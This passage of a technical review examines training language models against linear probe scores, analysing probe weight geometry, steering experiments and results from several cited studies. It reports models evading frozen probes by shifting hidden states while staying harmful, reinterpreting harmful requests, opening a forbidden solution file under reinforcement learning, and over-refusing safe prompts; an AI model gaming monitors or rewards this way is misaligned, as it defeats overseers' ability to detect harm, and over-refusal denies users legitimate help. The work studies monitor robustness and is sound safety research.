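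Even with a frozen reader, training can still raise the score by changing the text. Fel and colleagues stress this after long training runs in which answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals that scored as harmless. Prasad and colleagues likewise concede that evasion might become the easier option with more optimisation than their 360 steps. The covariance formula gives a reason to expect this, because once most outputs have the concept, the remaining gain comes from whatever else still covaries with the score.

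### Refitting the probe

Libon and colleagues defend a different change, in which the gradient still passes through the score but the probe is refitted after every update, so that its score stays informative as the hidden states drift. In their runs, the refitted probe's weight vector turned by up to about 90 degrees. The concept's direction may have turned less, because the weight vector also turns when the noise around the concept changes.

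The easiest way to satisfy a frozen probe is to shift the hidden states of all answers across its boundary, and refitting the probe cancels this shift. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* plots hidden states under a frozen probe, and the harmful and benign answers move across the boundary together and remain separable. Refitting on the same labelled answers adjusts the probe's constant term to match the shift, so the model's own answers score as badly as before. The loss then stays high until the current network represents those answers more like the benign examples than the harmful ones.

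Refitting the probe can also reduce the weight on suppressors. If training disturbs the noise correlation that gives a suppressor its weight, the next fit will weight the suppressor less. A frozen probe would keep the old weight, however badly the suppressor now cancelled the noise.

Correlates, however, persist through refitting, because they come from the labelled answers, which stay the same throughout training. If harmful answers in that collection tend to be longer or more detailed than benign ones, every new fit will find the same association. In the worked example, suppose $c$ is an unwanted concept that is fully present in a text, so that $c = 1$, and all noise is zero. The readout is $7.2 + 9.6\,g$, which is about 16.4 at the correlate's usual value of 0.96. It falls below zero once $g$ drops below −0.75, and it matches the readout of the average text without the concept at $g \approx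 -2.5$. The policy can therefore lower the readout by reducing $g$ while the concept stays present. Refitting on the old labels does not prevent this, since $g$ still follows $c$ in the labelled texts even if the policy has learned to separate them.

Some of the answers Libon and colleagues obtained are at least compatible with this. Their models became less harmful, but they rarely refused, and many answers reinterpreted the request or broke down into disrupted text. Such answers differ from the labelled harmful examples in many ways besides harmfulness. To remove a correlate that the policy has learned to exploit, the researchers would need labels for the policy's new outputs, in which the correlate and the concept no longer reliably occur together. Those labels have to come from the expensive judge that the probe was supposed to replace, although the judge might need to label far fewer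 outputs than if it scored all of them.

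## How far measured probe weights lie from the concept's direction

The first position assumes that the weight vectors of real probes point largely away from the concept's direction. Nobody can observe that direction, so researchers compare the weights with the pattern or the difference of means. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports the largest set of such measurements, on 150 probes.

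### The 150 probes

Language models often do better on a question if they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. The researchers took the hidden state at each token of such a chain and substituted it for the last hidden state of a prompt that asked for the answer directly. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. They did this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks at three late layers. For each combination of model, task and layer, they fitted a logistic probe to predict the label, choosing the penalty on large weights by cross-validation. On held-out questions, the average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

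In both models, the median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99, but the median cosine between the weight vector and the pattern was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. Squared, these are about 9% and 5%. If training moved the average failed state exactly along the weight vector until its readout matched that of the average recovering state, the failed state would cover only that share of the distance between the two means, measured along the line that joins them. The figure in the worked example is 42%, so these probes' weight vectors are tilted much further from the pattern.

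The other 91% or 95% of the weight vector's squared length can still help detection by cancelling noise. Whether training would move hidden states along the weights depends on the training procedure, so we can't infer it from the squared cosines. A cosine of 0.30 is far above chance, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

The cosine of 0.99 is less informative than it looks, because for a least-squares probe the pattern and the difference of means agree by algebra, whatever the difference of means contains. In the worked example with a penalty of 1, their cosine is also 0.99, although 70% of the filter's squared length lies on the correlate.

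The researchers ruled out one correlate, a state's position in the chain, as the main source of the probes' accuracy. Early states recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position. They shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which left position as the only thing to learn, and fitted control probes to the result. These probes reached an AUROC of only 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen. They could run this check because every state's position is known, which is not true of most correlates.

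### How much is estimation error

Some of the tilt may come from too little data. The researchers fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The two least similar of the five weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen. The same comparison across the five fits gave 0.99 for both the pattern and the difference of means.

An agreement of 0.82 is weaker than it sounds, because any two versions share three quarters of their training questions. Write the fitted weights as $w^* + e$, where $w^*$ is what unlimited data would give and $e$ is estimation error at right angles to it. If each question contributes a small independent amount to $e$, the expected cosine between two versions is

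$$\frac{1 + 0.75\,\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{\lVert e\rVert^2}{\lVert w^*\rVert^2}.$$

Even weights that were pure error would have a cosine of 0.75 with each other. A cosine of 0.82 gives $\epsilon \approx 2.6$, so error would make up roughly 70% of the squared length for Llama, and about 64% for Qwen. These estimates are rough, and pessimistic because they use the least similar pair. If they were right and the error were at right angles to the pattern, removing the error would raise the squared cosines from 9% to about 32% for Llama and from 5% to about 15% for Qwen.

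The problem is clearer with smaller samples. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, fitted sentiment probes to two halves of a dataset that shared no topics, with about 30 pairs of messages in each half. For English text in one Gemma 4 model, the two weight vectors had an average cosine of 0.52, compared with 0.86 for the two differences of means. When the halves don't overlap, the cosine estimates the share of squared length that is not error, so noise made up about half of the weight vector's squared length. A probe at the same layer still classified 98% of new messages correctly. The difference of means was more reproducible in all 23 cases they compared, though they had selected the layers for its reproducibility.

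Tuning the penalty makes a probe's weights more stable. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, refitted probes 20 times, each time after dropping a random fifth of the examples. The median agreement between refits was 0.81 with a fixed penalty and 0.90 with a penalty tuned on validation data. Two such training sets share about 80% of their examples, so by the same rough calculation 0.81 is hardly more than pure error would produce. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average.

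When a network is trained on a frozen probe's score, estimation error in the probe matters as much as a suppressor does, because the gradient follows the fitted weights, including the part that more data would have removed. Wehner and Fritz fitted their toxicity probe to 500 replies, so it probably contains a good deal of this error.

### What a penalty removes

To see why a penalty acts mainly on suppressors, take the family of penalised filters, $w_\lambda \propto (B+\lambda I)^{-1} m$, and choose axes along which the within-class noise is uncorrelated, which are the eigenvectors of $B$. If the noise along one axis has variance $e_k$ and the mean difference has component $m_k$, the weight on that axis is

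$$\frac{m_k}{e_k+\lambda}.$$

A penalty $\lambda$ hardly changes the weight on axes where the noise variance $e_k$ is much larger than $\lambda$. On axes where $e_k$ is much smaller than $\lambda$, the weight drops from $m_k/e_k$ to about $m_k/\lambda$. The worked example has three of these low-variance axes.

| Axis | Noise variance | Component of mean difference | Weight at $\lambda=0$ | Weight at $\lambda=1$ |
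|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept coordinate minus 2.1 times suppressor | 0.027 | 0.42 | 15.6 | 0.41 |
| Correlate | 0.1 | 0.96 | 9.6 | 0.87 |
| Concept coordinate plus 0.47 times suppressor | 1.33 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.39 |

The penalty divides the first weight by 38, the second by 11 and the third by less than 2. The suppressor's large weight came through the first axis, so this penalty leaves shares of 26% for the concept, 4% for the suppressor and 70% for the correlate.

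This doesn't take an extreme penalty, since $\lambda = 1$ is only about twice the example's average noise variance per coordinate, 0.49. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* measured detection along this family for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The best probes had a $\lambda$ of roughly one to three times the average variance and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. At the probe end of the family, the cosine with the difference of means was only 0.25 to 0.46. A comparable penalty raises the cosine to 0.95 in the worked example, which suggests that noise in real hidden states is far more uneven across directions than in the example.

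The same penalty value can have a large effect in one model and a negligible effect in another, because the variance of the coordinates differs between models. The average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in the Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in the Gemma model. Standardising the coordinates first makes penalties easier to compare. For example, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) applies a penalty of 10 to standardised hidden states.

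Without a penalty, a small sample distorts the probe's weights. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* estimated its directions from 2,944 answers for truthfulness and 1,000 reviews for sentiment, while the hidden states have several thousand coordinates. Along some directions, no training example differs from its class mean, so the estimated noise is exactly zero. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the formula puts nearly all the weight on those directions. They look noiseless only because the sample is small, so this limit is not Fisher's discriminant, and the resulting probe can do worse on new data than a penalised one.

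### Why some probes lie close to the difference of means

Other measurements give much higher cosines. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic probes for compassion and honesty in two larger models and compared the probe weights with the difference of means at every layer.

| Concept | Hidden states | Cosine with difference of means | Squared |
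|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a reasoning state recovers the answer | single tokens | 0.30 (Llama), 0.23 (Qwen), measured against the pattern | 9%, 5% |
| Truthfulness and sentiment | last token of a text | 0.25 to 0.46 | 6% to 21% |
| Compassion | average over a response | 0.99 (Llama), 0.98 (Qwen) | 98%, 96% |
| Honesty | average over a response | 0.94 (Llama), 0.80 (Qwen) | 88%, 64% |

The equations for a penalised logistic probe help to explain the spread. Let $y_i$ be +1 or −1 for example $i$, let $q_i$ be the probability that the probe assigns to the wrong label, and let $\alpha$ be the penalty. Setting the derivatives of the penalised loss to zero gives

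$$\alpha w = \frac1n\sum_i q_i\, y_i\, h_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i q_i\, y_i = 0.$$

The $q_i$ add up to the same total in both classes by the second equation, so the weight vector is always proportional to a difference of two weighted means, in which each example counts in proportion to $q_i$. If the probe is about equally confident on every example, this is the ordinary difference of means. If it is highly confident on most of them, the few hard examples near the boundary determine the direction.

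Herbster and colleagues give a similar explanation for their lowest figure, which comes from the case where the two classes overlap most. Unlike the chain-of-thought study, they also used only 50 training scenarios or prompts per trait, produced the two classes with opposite system prompts, and averaged hidden states over whole responses, which removes token-to-token variation that a probe on single tokens has to cancel. The published results don't show which of these differences matters most.

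Relying on hard examples can also make a probe give weight to features it doesn't need. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, under conditions chosen to favour a clean probe, one that uses only the concept's features. The concept has its own coordinates, which alone separate the two classes perfectly. The probe maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples, as logistic regression without a penalty also does on separable data if trained long enough. If other features separate the classes among those nearest examples, the probe will use them. The proof adds a small weight on these features to a clean probe. This moves the nearest examples further from the boundary, and the other examples are far enough away to stay outside the old margin, so the margin grows.

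Suppose the first coordinate carries the concept, the examples with the concept are $(1, 0.5)$ and $(5, -2)$, and the examples without it are $(-1, -0.5)$ and $(-5, 2)$. The first coordinate alone would classify all four correctly, yet the maximum-margin weights are proportional to $(1, 0.5)$, with 20% of their squared length on the second coordinate. The difference of means has the opposite sign on the second coordinate, because the two distant examples dominate the averages.

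The theorem shows only that the extra weight is not zero, and it could be small. To remove a concept, Kumar and colleagues also trained networks against a probe that was learning at the same time. On most datasets, these networks kept about as much of the concept as networks trained without the probe.

### What a cosine cannot tell apart

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) converts standardised weights back to the original units before comparing two probes, because the cosine between them depends on the coordinates. The chain-of-thought study did the same, so its 9% and 5% refer to the network's own activations.

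Even in the right coordinates, a probe can have a high cosine with the difference of means and still contain nuisance components, as does the penalised filter in the worked example, whose cosine is 0.95. The compassion probes of Herbster and colleagues could have the same problem, since responses written under compassionate and dismissive system prompts may differ in length and tone as well as compassion.

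The filter's cosine with the difference of means can also fall when the probe improves. In the example, balancing the data so that the correlate no longer varies with the concept lowers this cosine from 0.65 to 0.46, but raises the filter's cosine with the concept's own direction from 0.39 to 0.46.

The low cosine may instead come from the difference of means. In the Gemma model, the difference of means detected truthfulness and sentiment hardly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63, while the best probes reached 0.97 and 0.98. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* concludes that most of the sentiment vector's length lies along directions that don't carry the concept. Even a probe that pointed exactly along the concept's direction would have a low cosine with such a vector.

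A cosine of 0.30 could come from suppressors, correlates, estimation error or a poor reference vector, and each needs its own test. Fitting the probe on separate data reveals estimation error, and multiplying the weights by the covariance removes suppressors. Testing for correlates requires examples in which either the correlate or the concept is present without the other. Bajwa and Poesio used such a dataset for sycophancy, in which 29% of the non-sycophantic examples are replies that agree with a user who is right. A probe that had learned only to detect agreement would misclassify these replies. The dataset does not test for correlates that its designers did not think of.

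## Whether the network itself uses what the probe reads

The nuisance argument assumes that the concept changes only if the hidden state moves along the concept's own direction. One can reject this assumption and still accept that a probe's weights lie mostly in other directions. Later layers also have to recover the concept from a noisy hidden state, so training may have given them weights much like the probe's. Lowering a suppressor would then change the network's behaviour, because later layers would compute as if the concept were present even though the hidden state had not moved along the concept's direction.

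### Later layers as readers

In the worked example, the step along the filter closes the gap in the probe's readout but moves the concept's coordinate only 35% of the way. If a later layer estimates the concept as $u\cdot h$, then on this objection the relevant measure is how far the step moves that estimate, compared with the estimate's usual difference between the two classes.

| How the later layer estimates the concept | Its weights on $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$ | Share of its own gap crossed |
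|---|---|---|
| From the concept coordinate alone | $(1,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 35% |
| With some noise removed | $(0.53,\ -0.21,\ 0)$ | 62% |
| With as much noise removed as possible | $(7.2,\ -13.9,\ 0)$ | 165% |

If the layer removes noise as thoroughly as the probe does, its estimate overshoots. Lowering the suppressor alone by 1.04 units would move this estimate from one class average to the other.

Later layers probably filter out noise to some extent, because a layer that must respond to "cat" without responding to "happy" needs tilted weights for the same reason a probe does. But a network learns its weights from all its training text, whereas a probe adapts to the noise in perhaps a thousand labelled examples, so the two filters should be similar only where the noise is similar. There is no reason to expect later layers to share the probe's estimation error. They would respond to the correlates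 the probe picked up only if these also accompanied the concept in the network's training text.

### The concept as written and as read

The objection depends on the difference between the direction $d$ in which the hidden state $h$ moves when a concept changes in the input and the direction $u$ to which later computation responds. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) works out how the two are related at a language model's last layer, where the probability of each next word $y$ is proportional to $e^{h\cdot\gamma_y}$ and $\gamma_y$ is a fixed vector for that word.

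A concept can be defined by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. If the differences between their unembedding vectors, $\gamma_{\text{queen}}-\gamma_{\text{king}}$, $\gamma_{\text{woman}}-\gamma_{\text{man}}$ and so on, all point the same way, $u$ is that shared direction. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then proportional to $u\cdot h$, where $h$ is the hidden state. Unlike a fitted probe, $u$ doesn't include features that merely correlate with the concept. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for gender could learn to detect French, but $u$ would not change.

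The written direction comes from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Adding it to the hidden state should change the gender of the next word without changing any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language, so it must be at right angles to the read directions of those other concepts. Suppose gender is read along $(1, 0)$ and language along $(1, 1)$. Adding $(1, 0)$ would change both, while adding $(1, -1)$ would change only gender.

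To get from one direction to the other, Park, Choe and Veitch replace the ordinary inner product with one under which the read directions of independent concepts are orthogonal. They call it the causal inner product. Assuming that independent concepts are uncorrelated across a randomly drawn word of the vocabulary, they derive a family of such inner products and use the simplest:

$$\langle u, u'\rangle = u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}u', \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}u.$$

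In Llama 2, adding the gender vector $d$ after the words "Long live the" made "queen" more likely than "king" but barely changed the relative probability of "king" and "King".

This resembles the relation between filter and pattern that Haufe and colleagues proved, but theirs uses the covariance of the hidden states, which describes the data. Park, Choe and Veitch use the inverse covariance of the word vectors, which describes the network's output layer. The two conversions can give different results, and the second applies only at the last layer. A probe is usually applied in the middle of the network, and many later blocks process the hidden state, each with its own weights.

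*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, connects this geometry with training. It describes adding a probe's weight vector $w$ to a hidden state as a type mismatch, because the weights are a rule for scoring states, not a displacement. The paper proposes "dual steering", which adds the weights to the model's expected word vector instead. For a small push, this moves the hidden state along $F^{-1}w$, where $F$ is again the matrix of the output's sensitivities. The paper proves that, of all hidden states with a given probe score, dual steering finds the one that changes the output distribution least.

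The cost formula $C^{-1}w$ also gives the movement $F^{-1}w$ when an anchor on the outputs is the only cost. The proof that dual steering minimises changes to other concepts assumes that the probe's score equals the network's own log-odds for the concept. Under that assumption, raising the score always makes the concept more likely in the output, so the objection holds. If the probe also has weight on directions that don't affect the output, nearly all of the movement is along those directions, and the nuisance argument holds instead. Which argument is right depends on how much of the probe's weight is on directions that affect the output, which steering experiments can measure.

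### Steering at a fixed side effect

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, by Sadeghi and Becker, reports that Li and colleagues (2023) and Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that the difference of means can steer better than probe weights. AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark, found that the two directions can detect a concept equally well but have different effects when added to the hidden state. These studies compared fixed directions at a chosen strength, so one direction could do better partly because it disturbed the model more.

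Sadeghi and Becker steered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B along 14 directions, ranging from a probe to the difference of means, and held the disturbance fixed. They measured the disturbance as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities, in KL divergence, on 200 neutral sentences. For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the rise in the log-likelihood of a true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the model read the start of a restaurant or shop review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and they measured the rise in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

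In all six combinations of model and concept, the directions that steered best lay closer to the difference of means than the directions that detected best did. A sweep over ten depths gave the same result in 59 of 60 cases, though in four of those 59 the ranges of best directions overlapped. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the difference of means did not steer at all.

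For truthfulness, no direction clearly beat the difference of means at the main layer. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the difference of means. However, the sentiment directions came from review excerpts of up to 120 words, while steering was applied to a shorter prompt with a different ending. When Sadeghi and Becker estimated the directions from the steering prompts instead, the gain vanished in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The best steering directions were still closer to the difference of means in all six combinations.

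The table gives the steering effect of a direction near the best probe as a multiple of the effect of the difference of means. The expected values assume that only the component of the steering vector along the difference of means affects behaviour.

| Concept | Model | Expected | Measured | Measured with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
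| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.33 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

These figures are strong evidence against the strict form of the objection, that later layers use exactly the probe's weights. For a small push of length $a$ along a unit vector $v$, the behaviour changes by about $a\,(u\cdot v)$. If the strict form were true, $u$ would point along $w$, and a push along $w$ would have the largest effect for its length. An equally long push along the difference of means would have only 0.25 to 0.46 times that effect, because that is its cosine with $w$. The push along $w$ could also be 1.3 to 1.5 times as long for the same side effect. The probe direction should therefore have steered roughly three to six times as strongly as the difference of means, but in the main experiment it was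 never stronger.

The opposite assumption, that only the part along the difference of means affects behaviour, predicts the measured effects much better. Across the 14 directions, its predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with those effects. If this assumption held exactly, a training step along the probe's weights that closed the readout gap would produce only 6% to 21% of the behavioural change that the full difference of means produces. This supports the nuisance argument for networks whose later layers do not change.

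A weaker version of the objection remains, in which later layers use their own filter, which only partly resembles the probe's. In the main sentiment experiment, one intermediate direction steered 1.29 times as strongly as the difference of means in Llama and 1.51 times as strongly in Qwen, against predictions of 1.12 and 1.19. This direction's lower side effect explains the predicted part of the gain. The rest must come from a component at right angles to the difference of means, so later layers responded to that component too. But most of this evidence disappears with matched texts, which suggests that the difference of means had picked up features specific to full reviews and the intermediate direction had removed some of them.

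Gemma fits neither assumption well. Its difference-of-means vector steers the model but barely detects either concept. Sadeghi and Becker attribute the low predictions to the part of this vector that doesn't carry the concept, which also doesn't steer the model. The ratio of 1.30 is also partly due to a change in the truthfulness prompt. Matching the texts meant dropping an instruction from that prompt, and without it the effect of the difference-of-means vector fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats.

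The study used directions computed from a formula instead of trained probes, and a change in answer margin may not change the model's answer. Good steering also does not show that the difference of means is free of features that merely correlate with the concept. Positive reviews may differ from negative ones in enthusiasm or formality, for example, and pushing along those features could also make positive words more likely.

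### Which parts of the weights reach the output

Other experiments examine the components of the weight vector. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) covers 50 concepts in four language models. It expresses the effect of a small push as the product of three factors: how much the push changes the output (capacity), how readily the context allows the concept to become more likely (responsiveness), and whether the change favours words that express the concept (alignment). The capacity of a unit direction $v$ is $\sqrt{v^\top F v}$.

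Capacity was concentrated in an effective 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the hidden state's dimensions, and these directions varied with the context. Differences of means had 26% more capacity than probes of the same length, and probes had 38% more than random directions. When Shafran and Geva fitted probes only within high-capacity directions, the median steering effect rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. The unrestricted probes had therefore put considerable weight on directions that contributed little to detection and had little effect on the output. Some of that weight was presumably estimation error. However, the comparison did not hold the side effect constant, and the side effect also grows with capacity.

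In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) more directly compared what a single truth probe reads with what affects the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and used a sparse autoencoder to split its hidden state into 16,384 features. They ranked the features once by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

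They then removed groups of features from the hidden state. Removing features on both lists reversed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing equally large groups that ranked high only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random groups reversed 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's readout by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. A network could therefore raise this probe's score mostly through features that hardly affect its answers.

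When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the data and removed them on the other, the contrast shrank to 12% against 8.5%. Removal also cannot test a feature that is already inactive. Selecting features by both their activity and their match with the probe raised the share of reversed answers from 6.1% to 17.6%. Training could activate features that these removals never tested.

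### What a failed steering test leaves open

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a probe that detected errors that spread through a model's chain of thought. Steering along the probe's weights affected error rates no more than steering along a random direction. The obvious explanation is that the weights consist of nuisance components.

An experiment with a small model shows why this conclusion can be wrong. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on puzzles in which it combines six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack from dead ends. Probes predicted whether its final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.94 near the end of a solution. The researchers steered the model with the probe weights, the difference of means, and vectors optimised directly to make a correct answer more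 likely.

None of the pushes helped consistently. In the tests on attention heads, which used 256 puzzles, the difference of means corrected at most five answers, and the run that corrected five spoiled four others. An optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three, and the probe weights, applied to all 22 heads, corrected three and spoiled seven. The pushes did change the length of the solutions and the amount of backtracking.

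If nuisance components had caused the probe's failure, the other two kinds of vector should have done better. More likely, the probe failed because a correct answer depends on the particular numbers in each puzzle, and no fixed vector can supply the right arithmetic. The hidden state can contain the information that a search is going badly even if later layers cannot use it to choose a better move. For a concept of this kind, a null result provides no evidence about how the probe's weights divide into concept and nuisance.

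An intervention can also fail because of the layer where it is applied. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied five kinds of factual and pattern-completion task in Gemma-2-2B. At layer 15 of 26, a small nonlinear network could recover the right answer from the hidden state more than 70% of the time, but applying the model's own output matrix to the same state never produced it. Steering with the difference of means had no effect around this depth and worked only in late layers. Sadeghi and Becker found nearly the reverse for truthfulness in Llama. The effect of the difference of means was largest at layer 10 of 32 and almost zero at layer 28, although a probe at layer 28 still had an AUROC of 0.94.

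The effect of steering also depends on the prompt. Shafran and Geva found that, as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability added by steering went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already the most likely. Steering toward a concept will therefore appear to fail wherever no word for that concept is already likely in the context, whichever direction the researcher chooses.

If steering along a probe's direction has no effect, the result is informative only if another direction steers the same concept at the same layer and on the same prompts. A positive result needs a comparison with a random direction, because almost any perturbation can change an uncertain answer. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward abstaining (answering "I don't know"), a random direction with the same side effect raised abstention on uncertain errors by up to 9 percentage points, while the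 difference of means raised it by 18 to 44. Even with both controls, steering cannot distinguish nearly identical directions, such as the compassion probes of Herbster and colleagues and the corresponding difference of means.

All these tests are also run on a network with fixed weights. Training on a probe's score can change the later layers as well as the hidden state, so a direction may start or stop affecting behaviour during training. Only repeating the steering test on the trained network can show whether that has happened.

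## What changed in experiments that trained on a probe score

Several groups have now trained networks on probe scores, with and without a gradient through the score.

### Gradient through a frozen probe

Libon and colleagues started with two models that comply with most harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which never learned to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals disabled. They scored the models' answers to 100 requests from JailbreakBench using StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that rates from 0 to 1 how much an answer helps with a harmful request. After training through frozen probes, the probe loss was zero, but both models still scored above 0.40 for harmfulness.

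A plot of the Llama model's first five training steps shows harmful and benign answers crossing the boundary together. Its axes are the probe's direction and the direction of greatest remaining variation. Libon and colleagues conclude that training shifted the representation without restructuring the concept.

The plot is good evidence that the hidden states shifted, but it doesn't identify the direction they moved in. Any movement that lowers the score has a component along $-w$, so observing that component doesn't mean the hidden states moved parallel to $w$. The plot shows only two of 4,096 dimensions, and movement along the pattern, a correlate or a suppressor would look the same on the probe's axis.

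Fel and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same models and data. The harmfulness scores started at 0.70 and 0.71, and training through a fixed probe lowered them only to between 0.53 and 0.62.

Wehner and Fritz also found a small effect when they passed the gradient through a frozen probe. Ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and adding the probe penalty held it to 35%. That is a difference of three replies on 100 test prompts, from a single training run. A stronger penalty hardly helped. When they varied the penalty's weight from 1 to 1,000 in a separate sweep with ten probes, the toxic share stayed between 32% and 42%, compared with 40% without a penalty.

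Wehner and Fritz's ten probes also offer a rough test of whether estimation error explains why the penalty had so little effect. Each probe was fitted to a different set of 500 replies, and the weight vectors had an average cosine of only 0.25 with each other. By the earlier estimate for sets that don't overlap, about three quarters of each weight vector's squared length was error. Using the ten probes in rotation should average out most of that error, reducing its share to about 23%. Yet the toxic share was 35% with ten probes, the same as with one. Estimation error is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the penalty did so little, although a test on 100 prompts could miss a modest improvement. A simpler explanation is that the ordinary loss was training the model to write toxic comments, so reducing the concept would have raised that loss.

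### Gradient through an updated probe

Behaviour did change when Libon and colleagues updated the probe after every training step. In the replication by Fel and colleagues, harmfulness fell to between 0.05 and 0.07 after 50 updates, but the models answered only 36% to 52% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless requests that sound dangerous. Among checkpoints that kept 95% of the original model's general abilities and answered at least 80% of the safe prompts, the lowest harmfulness scores were 0.16 for Mistral and 0.19 for Llama.

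In the checkpoints that Libon and colleagues selected, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful requests. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The researchers fitted a new probe to this model and applied it to a similar recipe. The word "bomb" got the highest score, so the probe evidently still responded to the word in a harmless text.

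Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B against dishonesty probes and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model's statements under pressure contradict its stated beliefs. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe at each layer and to 0.75 with several. The answers stayed coherent, and the gains came from challenging false premises or admitting facts that the original model had concealed. This is the best evidence so far that a gradient through the probe's score can change a concept as intended.

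Probes refitted after training had about the same AUROC whether the training had removed most of the harmful behaviour or left much of it in place. Before harmfulness training, the best linear probes had an AUROC of 0.88 for Mistral and 0.89 for Llama. New probes reached 0.88 and 0.90 after training with frozen probes, which left much of the harmful behaviour in place, and 0.87 and 0.90 after training with updated probes, which removed most of it. These AUROCs were measured on existing labelled answers, not on answers the networks wrote after training.

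### The same score as a sampled reward

Separating the effects of the weight vector from those of the training procedure requires runs that use the same probe in different ways, as Fel and colleagues did for harmfulness. When they backpropagated through the probe's score, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether or not they refitted the training probe. When they used the same probe to supply a sampled reward, harmfulness also fell quickly, but the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. The reward also made the Llama model refuse nearly every safe prompt for part of the run.

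They also added the direct gradient to a run that had been working without it. In that run, a frozen copy of the model computed the loss, which reached the policy only through its token probabilities. Adding a hinge loss on the policy's own hidden states lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 for Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama. Each setting had only one training run, but both tests indicate that the direct gradient caused most of the damage to the original probe.

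The file-opening experiment supports the same conclusion. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the number puzzles raised the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference. Penalties based on the concept nearly eliminated the behaviour, with or without a gradient through the score, and the models solved 96% to 98% of puzzles without the file. They could earn the full reward legitimately because the target was always the lowest number in the range given in the prompt. The change also carried over to chess puzzles, which training had not included. The original model opened a forbidden solution file in 30% of chess attempts, compared with at most 0.4% for the penalised models.

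In these runs, the original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 with gradient through the score, and to between 0.87 and 0.90 in the other variants. A refitted probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case. Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the probe's threshold, so a shift of all hidden states could explain much of the fall.

A gradient reached the hidden states in both the file-opening run and Libon and colleagues' harmfulness runs through a frozen probe. The file-opening run also kept the sampled reward, so the policy could get more reward by opening the file less often, whatever the gradient did to its hidden states. In the harmfulness runs, the gradient was the only training pressure, so the failure of frozen probes there does not conflict with the file-opening result.

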